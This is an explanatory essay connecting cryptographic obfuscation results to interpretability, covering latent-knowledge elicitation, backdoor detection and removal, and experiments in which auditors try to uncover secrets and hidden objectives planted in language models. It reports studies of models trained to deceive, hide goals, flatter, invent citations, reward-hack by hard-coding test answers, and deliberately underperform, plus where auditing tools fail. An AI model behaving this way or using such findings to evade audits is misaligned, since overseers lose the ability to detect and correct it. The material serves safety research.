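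Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth did obtain a weaker form of extraction from assumptions that one can test in the usual way. If a program cannot recognise a witness for its own output, the extractor only has to return something that the program cannot tell from a witness. They derive this form from a three-message protocol in which only the verifier can check the proof. The protocol relies on a fixed hash function for which no efficient program can print many more colliding strings than its own code can store.

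In 2020, they had no explicit extractor for the plain form from standard assumptions and left constructing one as an open question. They offered no evidence that any existing candidate, including the function in the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, is weakly extractable, though these candidates may be, even if iO exists.

The table below lists the cases, with "advice" for individual auxiliary input and z for common auxiliary input.

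| Kind of extraction | What the program has | What the extractor has | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input of any length | A random key and z | The same key and z | Impossible if iO exists |
| Common input and separate advice | A random key, z and its own advice | The same key and z, and its own advice | Impossible if iO exists |
| Separate advice only | A random key and its own advice | The same key, and advice that may depend on the program's | Open; the knowledge-of-exponent assumption claims it for one function |
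| Common input of limited length | A z shorter than the function's output | The same z | Possible under standard assumptions, with an explicit extractor |
| Uniformly random common input | A random key and a random string | The same key and string | Open in 2016 |
| One distribution for all functions with a given output length | A random key and a z from that distribution | The same key and z | Impossible if public-coin differing-inputs obfuscation for Turing machines and suitable hash functions exist |
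| Weak extraction, plain form | The extractor's key and advice of any length | The program's code and advice, and the choice of key | Open in 2020 |
| Weak extraction, generalised form with private checking | The extractor's key and advice of any length | The program's code and advice, and the choice of key | Possible if a suitable fixed hash function exists, along with standard tools |

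## Applying the argument to the weights of a neural network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Interpretability researchers who have the weights can run the network on any input, read every intermediate value and change any weight.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may use knowledge that never appears in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how to train a network to report such knowledge. Its example is a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. One network predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these videos, the diamond looks safe even though a thief has replaced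 it with a fake or tampered with the camera. A network that predicts such a video correctly must represent the tampering in some form.

One remedy is to add a part called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it on simple cases in which they know the right answer. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

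- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. When a theft is too clever for people to notice, only the direct translator reports it. The training examples do not determine which of them training will produce.

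Christiano and his co-authors reject a training method if they can think of one plausible case where it fails. They considered having people stage thefts and label the results, and giving those people AI assistants to help them understand more. Both methods produce correct labels for more cases, but a more capable predictor may rely on facts about the world that no labeller understands. They compare this to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe and a computer that can run it. Finding the part of the code that corresponds to a diamond might take far less time than discovering the laws of physics. But they wanted a way to confirm that a proposed match is right, whatever the code looks like, and they did not have one.

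### The weights as auxiliary input

A reporter that works no matter what the predictor has learned is much like an extractor that works for every auxiliary input. Bitansky and colleagues proved their theorem about one-way functions, not neural networks, so this comparison extends their argument beyond what they proved.

| In the theorem | In interpretability |
|---|---|
| The universal program, which runs any circuit it receives | The inference code, which runs any weights it receives |
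| The auxiliary input z | The weights |
| The random key e | The prompt |
| The printed value y | The network's output |
| The hidden input x | Something the network computes on the way to its output |
| The extractor, fixed before anyone chooses z | An interpretability tool, fixed before anyone chooses the weights |

The comparison requires that networks can compute whatever circuits can. A neuron can add two inputs, subtract 1, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When each input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 only if both are 1, so it works as an AND gate. A neuron that subtracts its input from 1 works as a NOT gate. These two gates are enough to build any circuit, so one can translate a circuit into a network gate by gate, with about as many neurons as the circuit has gates.

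Suppose someone translates the obfuscated circuit from the theorem into weights. The network takes e as its prompt and outputs fₑ(x) for a hidden x. If an efficient tool could find a suitable x from these weights, anyone could extract one from the circuit by translating it and running the tool. The theorem rules this out. So if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient tool can recover such hidden values from every set of weights. The translated network has about as many layers as the circuit, so this argument leaves open whether an efficient tool could do so for all networks with only a few layers.

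The argument proves that hard cases exist, but not that training produces them. Similarly, nobody knows an efficient way to factor every large number on an ordinary computer, but finding a factor is easy for the half of whole numbers that are even.

### How trained weights differ from obfuscated code

Developers do not normally run an obfuscator on a network. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their iO-based construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, meaning that its workings are very hard to follow even though nobody set out to hide them.

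Work on backdoors gives a stronger reason to think that training on examples would not produce the theorem's circuit. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave on certain inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of the examples. If training on m labelled examples produces a network that follows the attacker's rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get a network that predicts the rule equally well. Training therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender can reconstruct any rule that it does install.

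The same reasoning applies to the circuit C of Bitansky and colleagues, which prints fₑ(PRFₖ(e)) on input e. Someone without k cannot predict its output for a new e, because the hidden input PRFₖ(e) looks random to them, and a one-way function with predictable outputs would be easy to invert by trying random inputs. So no efficient training procedure can produce a network that behaves like C from examples of its behaviour alone. Training could produce one if the data also contained k, but then researchers with the data would have k too.

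This is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce this particular counterexample, but much weaker evidence that trained weights are readable. Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or manipulate the random choices made in training. Even a successful defender only gets a second network that behaves like the first. Retraining the SmartVault's predictor would produce another predictor, which might be just as hard to read.

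A company that trains a model also has the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An extractor with this history is more like one with individual auxiliary input, whose advice may depend on how the program was made. Christiano and colleagues note that the defender in their impossibility proof could easily find the trigger if given the original secret key. By analogy, they suggest that the training history may be enough to find what is hidden in the finished weights.

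In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights. ARC therefore wants to watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights. Winer thinks this method can probably extract all the facts a model learns, whereas arguments from cryptography suggest that extracting them all from the finished model is infeasible.

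Winer illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without training data. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determines its weights, but running that program means repeating the whole training. He suggests a useful description might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Someone who has downloaded only the weights lacks this training history, so their position is closer to the extractor's in the theorem.

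The theorem also applies to a tool fitted to one particular model, such as a small classifier trained on the model's internal values, if the fitting procedure is efficient. The procedure is itself a program that takes the weights as input, so the procedure and the fitted tool together form a single extractor that was fixed before anyone chose the weights. The same is true of years of study by a research team, if an efficient program could in principle do the same work. The theorem does not apply only if the fitting uses information that nobody could efficiently compute from the weights, such as the training history or correct labels from another source.

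### Answers that nobody can check

When an extractor returns x, anyone can compute fₑ(x) and compare it with y. There is often no such test for what a model believes. The human simulator passes every test that people can set, because it answers correctly whenever they would. Christiano, Cotra and Xu restrict their problem to concrete questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Someone can eventually settle this one by walking into the vault, but that may be too late to protect the diamond.

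The lack of a test also weakens the comparison with the theorem, whose proof requires a way to check whether an extractor has succeeded, even if only the program's maker can check. Without one, the proof does not rule out a tool that correctly reports a model's beliefs, but nobody could confirm that the reports are correct.

A narrower problem, called eliciting bad contexts, does have a test. Suppose an AI agent behaves well in its current situation but would behave badly in a related one, for instance by adding a security flaw to the code it writes. The task is to find a text that describes such a situation. Anyone can check a proposed text by running the model on it and reading the output, but finding one probably requires the weights, because there are far too many possible texts to try.

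A solution would help with debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. The systems might learn to avoid a counterargument that would change who wins. That counterargument is a bad context for the current winner, and a search could look for it. If the search takes a lot of compute, developers could run it occasionally and use the results to train a system that needs less.

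However, running the model confirms only that an output is bad, not that the model was disposed to behave badly. With enough optimisation, one can often find a text that makes a model print something harmful, even if the model would never do so in ordinary use.

A failed search for a bad context also doesn't show that none exists. Programs can check answers that they could not have found, such as the factors of a large number, so a model may react to a text that neither it nor anyone else could construct. If one-way functions exist, networks can compute them, so no efficient method can find a bad context for every network that has one. This limit doesn't require iO, but it is again about the worst case and may rarely matter for networks that nobody designed to resist the search.

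### Detecting planted changes

For some classes of models, cryptographers have proved under cryptographic assumptions that planted changes can be undetectable from the weights, a result that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took as their starting point. Christiano and colleagues gave the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They define it as a game:

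1. An attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

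The defender has the function's full description and can also draw random examples of its behaviour. The order of the steps matters. Suppose the class contains functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* before choosing f could make f output 1 at x* and f* output 1 at some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether it had been given f or f*.

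With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of outputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defence fails with probability proportional to dε, until it does no better than guessing. Their defender learns a new function from examples and checks whether it agrees with the given function on the suspicious input. If the attacker changed one input in a million, a sample of fewer than 200,000 examples misses every change at least four times in five, so the new function usually lacks the backdoor. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the defence more reliable.

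If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, this defence is also efficient. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if iO and one-way functions exist. An efficient defender then wins with probability at most negligibly above one half. The proof combines iO with a puncturable pseudorandom function, as the proof of Bitansky and colleagues does. This result is more discouraging in one respect, because the defender has the complete code and the input in question, and only has to answer yes or no.

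The attacker in this theorem writes the circuit directly, whereas Kaneko's attacker can only choose labels. Kaneko cites the theorem as an example of what becomes possible when an attacker chooses the function, and reports that experiments on four language models agreed with the analysis of labels.

Some defences use a program's structure without learning anything from examples. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues proved that for uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many bits the tree tests on the suspicious input.

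Suppose both trees have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one input in 2³⁰. If x* reaches a leaf after a questions in f and b questions in f*, then the trees differ on every input that gives the same answers to all these questions. That is at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so a + b must be at least 30, and one of the two paths must have at least 15 questions. Such long paths are rare for random inputs in f, because at most 1,000 leaves are that deep and each receives at most one input in 2¹⁵. A defender who raises the alarm at 15 questions therefore raises a false alarm on at most about 3 per cent of random inputs.

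Mechanistic defences look at how a program arrives at its answer, and they can depend heavily on how the program is written. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that differ on a single input, and the change is hard to detect in the altered one. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a search for unusual signals finds nothing. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form produces a part that is active on only two of all the possible inputs.

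Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, these circuits cannot be learned efficiently, so a defence would have to work without learning them. The answer matters for real networks because one pass through a network with a fixed number of layers is roughly this kind of computation.

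They studied backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since in deceptive alignment no attacker has to make the bad behaviour work for a random trigger. A defence that trains a fresh copy might also reproduce the problem, because training caused it. They therefore consider mechanistic defences more promising for this purpose, but had few examples of them.

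### Removing a flaw without finding it

You can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of its inputs. To compute 47 + 38, the user picks a random number, say 20. They ask P for 47 + 20 and 38 − 20, get 67 and 18, and then ask it for 67 + 18, which is 85. This works even if P always gives the wrong answer for 47 + 38. Each of the three requests has a 15 per cent chance of returning an error, so the result is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very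 unlikely, though the user never finds out which additions P gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that are accurate on average but may give wrong answers on inputs an attacker chooses. Their procedure makes only verifiable assumptions about the model, but it also assumes that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. If the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, one can compute a safe answer for any given input by combining the model's answers on other inputs. If they are close to a function in a class that includes shallow decision trees, one can produce an entire clean model. In both cases, the result is guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

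A common alternative, randomised smoothing, averages a model's answers at points near the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers at all of those points. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use queries that each look like an ordinary random input, so an attacker who corrupted the answers to many such inputs would visibly reduce the model's accuracy.

These procedures all use only black-box access, so a defender can sometimes make a model safe without extracting anything from it. But the assumption about correct answers excludes most tasks people use large networks for. For example, nobody has a linear formula for whether a video shows a real diamond. A procedure that removes a model's errors also does not reveal what the model knows.

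Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) later studied, in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, how to train classifiers that small changes to the input cannot easily mislead. They measure this by the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently, and consider classifiers for which this probability is at most Kr for every r. When inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is at most ε higher than that of the best of these, and for which the probability is at most a constant times Kr. Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy, but the classifiers they produced might be easy to mislead.

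For small r, the running time is about d to the power K²/ε², where d is the number of input coordinates, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants in the exponent. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is d¹⁰⁰, which is polynomial in d but far too long to be practical. Lange and colleagues also describe a recent model called testable sanitization. An algorithm in this model receives a finished classifier and must either reject it or return a similar one that is robust. This works for any distribution of inputs, but it guarantees robustness only over a distance smaller by a factor of √d.

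### Whether surprising behaviour has an explanation

Interpretability tools can explain a network's behaviour only if an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, one would expect someone to be able to explain why. Eric Neyman set out a precise version for circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

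A reversible circuit has as many output bits as input bits and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Suppose such a circuit has 30 input bits, and consider the 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet for some circuits none does. The circuit that flips every bit is an obvious example, because it turns the ten final zeros into ones.

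The computational no-coincidence conjecture generalises this to circuits with 3n bits and outputs that end in n zeros. It claims that there is a polynomial-time verifier, a program that reads a circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every circuit with the surprising property, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string does.

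The advice serves as an explanation. It need not be a proof, because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99 per cent were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever an instance of an NP problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that always output 1, but Neyman rejected it, partly because a verifier could test such a circuit on a few random inputs without using the advice.

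Hilton, a co-author of the backdoor paper who works at ARC, has clarified that the principle does not apply to every coincidence. Ten bits are enough to specify about a thousand properties. If each has a 1 per cent chance of holding, about ten will hold by luck, and those need no explanation.

The conjecture requires only that the advice exist. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit whose structure makes the surprising property obvious. The advice could contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, which are enough to confirm that the obfuscated circuit came from the original. Someone with only the obfuscated circuit might have no efficient way to find this advice. The conjecture could therefore be true even if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, which is one reason for ARC to collect its advice during training.

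ARC wants to explain why trained networks perform so much better on their training data than random networks do. It wants to use these explanations in calculations, such as estimates of how often a model would do something catastrophic, and unlike most interpretability researchers, it does not require that people be able to understand them. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

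Nobody has settled the conjecture. Neyman later commented that in experiments with one type of small reversible circuit, the circuits with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. Small circuits leave little room for hidden structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), shows that under one additional assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* also lists work by John Dunbar that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

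The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023 and later stopped working on it directly. In 2025 it turned to a more concrete goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It looks for methods that never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, yet estimate a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as running the network on random inputs would.

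Winer illustrates this rule with the numbers below 2³⁰, which he scores +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. If 600 of 1,000 random numbers score +1, ordinary sampling estimates an average score of 0.2. A method that follows ARC's rule starts from a general argument that the scores should balance out, and changes its estimate only for the numbers it has examined. Its estimate of the average is 200 divided by 2³⁰, or almost zero. If such a method is badly wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason that one could give the method as advice. The rule is meant for networks that may behave well on every input anyone has tried but badly on others.

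According to Winer, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling. But its accuracy is averaged over random weights, and trained weights are not random. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi criticised the search for explanations, arguing that one would have to decide how much of a limited explanation to devote to each part of a model's behaviour, and that nobody knew how. According to a later reply, ARC's plan has become much more concrete and no longer seems to require that decision. For trained networks, however, the plan still depends on finding structure and turning it into advice. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

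## Experiments on recovering hidden knowledge from trained networks

Researchers can test an interpretability tool on a network in which they have planted a secret themselves. Since they know the right answer, they can tell whether the tool has found it. If it fails, there are three possible explanations:

- The information is absent. The network may never have learned it, or it may have it in its weights but not use it in the run that the tool examines.
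- The information is present, but the tool misses it. Some other efficient method would find it.
- The information is computationally hidden, like the secret in the obfuscated circuit of Bitansky and colleagues. No efficient method would find it.

An experiment can show that a network contains information by showing that the network uses it. Recovering a secret by any practical method also shows that the secret isn't computationally hidden. But no experiment can prove that a secret is computationally hidden, because someone may still invent a method that finds it. Efficiency is also defined for problems of growing size, whereas an experiment examines networks of a few fixed sizes. An experiment can show at most that known methods do little better than guessing.

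### Small networks that recognise secret strings

In an experiment described in a 2026 forum post, researchers trained very small networks to recognise 16 secret strings of bits by giving a high output for those strings and a low output for all others. The researchers then tried to recover the secrets from the finished networks, which they had not obfuscated. As in the search for bad contexts, a proposed answer is easy to test, because anyone can run the network on it.

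The networks were trained in two ways. In balanced training, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In near-miss training, half were random strings and the rest were copies of secrets with some bits flipped at random. A copy counted as a secret only if it still matched one exactly.

Most of the search methods used hill-climbing, which started from a random string, flipped one or two bits at a time, and kept the changes that raised the network's output. Others followed the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest, and one of these is also used to find texts that jailbreak language models. The researchers also read candidate strings from the weights by writing a 1 wherever a neuron's weight for that bit was above a threshold. Each method was limited to about 2 per cent of the work of trying every string. With the same limit, random guessing would have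 found about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average.

The table shows how many of the 16 secrets the best method recovered on average. Each range covers four types of neuron.

| Hidden layers | Balanced training | Near-miss training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75 to 16 | 12.75 to 16 |
| 2 | 13.75 to 16 | 0.25 to 4.25 |
| 3 | 9.5 to 14.5 | 0.25 to 2 |

Near misses probably matter because they remove the slope that hill-climbing follows. Balanced training almost never includes a string close to a secret, so the network's output can rise gradually as a string gets closer. Near-miss training penalises this rise by requiring a low output whether a string has one wrong bit or fifteen, so the output does not show when a search is close.

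The networks did contain the secrets. The researchers ran the networks on every possible string, and in those with two or three layers and near-miss training, all 16 secrets scored higher than any other string.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a second network to take a small network's weights as input and output a list of likely secrets. They trained it on thousands of small networks whose secrets were known. On new three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets, its 16 best guesses included 1.82 of the 16 secrets on average, and its 1,024 best guesses included 3.28. Reading strings from the first layer's weights and improving them by hill-climbing found 1.68. The other searches found practically none.

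There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit strings, so these few successes cannot be luck. Some of the secrets were therefore not computationally hidden, although most search methods missed them. The weight reader's success varied widely within each network. It typically assigned the easiest secret a probability of about 1 in 5,000 and the hardest about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷, not much better than a blind guess.

A trained weight reader can also miss secrets that a simple method finds. On one-layer networks with 48-bit secrets, the weight reader's 16 best guesses included 7.17 of the secrets, while the simple method, reading the neurons and then hill-climbing from that reading, recovered 15.74. On three-layer networks with 34-bit secrets, both methods failed almost completely.

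The experiment does not show whether the secrets that no method recovered are computationally hidden or the tools are too weak to find them. The failure of known methods on toy networks does not prove that the problem is hard, and a forum post is modest evidence. Still, the result is some evidence that secrets in weights can be hard to find even when no one has tried to hide them. Anyone with the training data would not need to search the weights, because the secrets are in the data.

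### Language models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted secrets in language models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used three kinds of secret:

- A secret word. The model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never prints it. The word does not appear in the training data either, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.
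- A hidden instruction. The prompt contains an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the instruction but does not reveal it.
- The user's gender. One model answers every user as a woman and another answers every user as a man, but both deny knowing the user's gender. Asked how much iron the user needs, the first recommends 18 mg a day and the second 8 mg.

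Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that require the secret, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models given the secret in the prompt.

A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then had to guess the secret from a conversation with the secret-keeping model and the results of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for.

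Two of the black-box tools worked especially well. In prefilling, the researchers write the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply.

The white-box tools use the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's values into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). This shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at that layer. A related method finds the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which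 are active at a time. The auditor receives either descriptions of the active features or the tokens closest to them.

The table shows the results when the researchers asked the models directly for their secrets. The figures for the word and the gender are the percentages of correct guesses. For the hidden instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and the figure is a score for how close the best one came.

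| What the auditor receives | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Also tokens similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Also autoencoder feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Also autoencoder feature tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Also a prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
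| Also a prefilled user message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

According to Cywiński and colleagues, prefilling does much better than reading the activations because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. In many runs, the secret is therefore in the weights but absent from the activations. A prefilled answer makes the model continue as if it were revealing the secret, so the model has to compute the secret.

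The results for ordinary prompts support this explanation. When the researchers asked for a hint about the secret word, the model had to use the word to produce one. The auditor guessed the word from the hint alone 42 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when it also had the logit lens tokens. The success rate fell to 19 per cent when these tokens came from the original model, which had no secret, so the useful information came from the planted secret.

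Anyone with the weights can also prefill the model's answers, so these results compare two ways of using the same model. The black-box tools work better here because they control what the model computes, while the white-box tools only read what it computes in one run.

Prefilling rarely recovered the secret word, although the models had clearly learned it. Cywiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word as an output, and that asking for the word in another language helped.

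Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that earlier white-box tools had missed some hidden knowledge. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers trained theirs to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage, using activations from a model with no planted secrets. When they applied it to models with a secret word and asked for the word, it was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. The activations must therefore have contained the word more often than the earlier tools detected it.

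For the hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier white-box tool scored 52 per cent, both far below prefilling. The instruction was never computationally hidden, because it was in the prompt, encoded in Base64, which a few lines of code can decode. So Cywiński and colleagues had to choose an auditor that could not decode it.

The way researchers plant a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models hiding a word or a gender only on examples related to the secret. The models' activations became so biased towards the secret word that white-box tools found it unrealistically often. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They expect that secrets learned during ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model and so be harder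 to find.

### Audits without a known target

In these experiments, the auditor knew whether to look for a word, an instruction or a gender. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a harder test, in which four teams of people searched a model for a hidden objective without being told what it was. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found it. The objective was reward hacking, or earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In a similar experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

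People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, which gave the agent 56 models to investigate. One model always flatters the user. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and a third invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

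Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder method that rewards answers that keep the secret or a stronger one that also penalises confessions. After this training, all the models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

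The agent could hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools were again black-box. They use a second language model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, either as plain text, user messages or answers. These three methods raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58 per cent, but gave no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself.

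White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. For models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. One tool changed the activations to make the models more honest, but the models then often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

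How easily an auditor can find a behaviour depends on how the model learned it as well as on what the behaviour is. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

For one of the planted behaviours, the information was in the models, but the agent needed a better tool to notice it. These models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. When the models had been trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle.

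No white-box tool helped with the models that give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The tools for reading activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Probably none of these led the model to treat the user as an Anthropic researcher, so there was little for the tools to find. When a second language model helped the agent sample user messages, the target model produced messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 audits of another.

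An investigator can also fail even when a tool finds useful evidence. One planted behaviour was to pass impossible programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder provided a good clue by finding features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and never tested for hard-coding. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often ignored tools that would have helped, or spent its time on misleading results.

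None of these failures is evidence of computational hiding. The agent was a fairly small model that wrote at most about 25,000 tokens per audit and often did not use the evidence it had. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise gradually during training.

### An oracle that cannot name what it contains

Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools in these audits. But Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of the model suspected of hiding something can make the oracle worse at naming exactly what that model hides.

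Researchers fine-tuned copies of a language model with eight billion parameters, each to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then compared three kinds of oracle. The first learned from the activations of the original model, which hides no word, the second from those of a model that hides the same word as the model under test, and the third from those of a model that hides a different word.

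The difference was largest for models that give hints and were fine-tuned only on data about the secret word. The oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. For models trained to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

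An oracle's blind spot is specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva also fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On this model, an oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a model that hides "moon" did the opposite.

The word is present in the activations that these oracles fail to read, since the oracle trained on the original model finds it there. Bersia and Gaintseva also looked for the word inside the failing oracles with a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each candidate word by a fixed weighted sum of the activations and picks the highest. When the models under test had given hints, the probe identified the hidden word from the failing oracles' own activations about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Yet when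 they applied the logit lens to the same layer, the word typically ranked 8,788th in the oracle trained on "leaf" and third in the oracle trained on the original model.

The probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe could have learned to recognise the models instead of the words. Each word belonged to only two of the models in this test, and the probe was trained on some runs of these models and tested on other runs of the same models. Bersia and Gaintseva give this warning about their probes on the secret-keeping models. They split the oracle data in the same way, so the warning applies there too.

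In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Bersia and Gaintseva undid the changes that training had made to some of the oracle's layers. Undoing them in layers 18 to 23 restored the hidden word's probability the most. The information must therefore reach the oracle, and the changes to these layers stop it from reaching the output. When the oracle fails, it is often confident in its wrong answer, so a user gets no warning.

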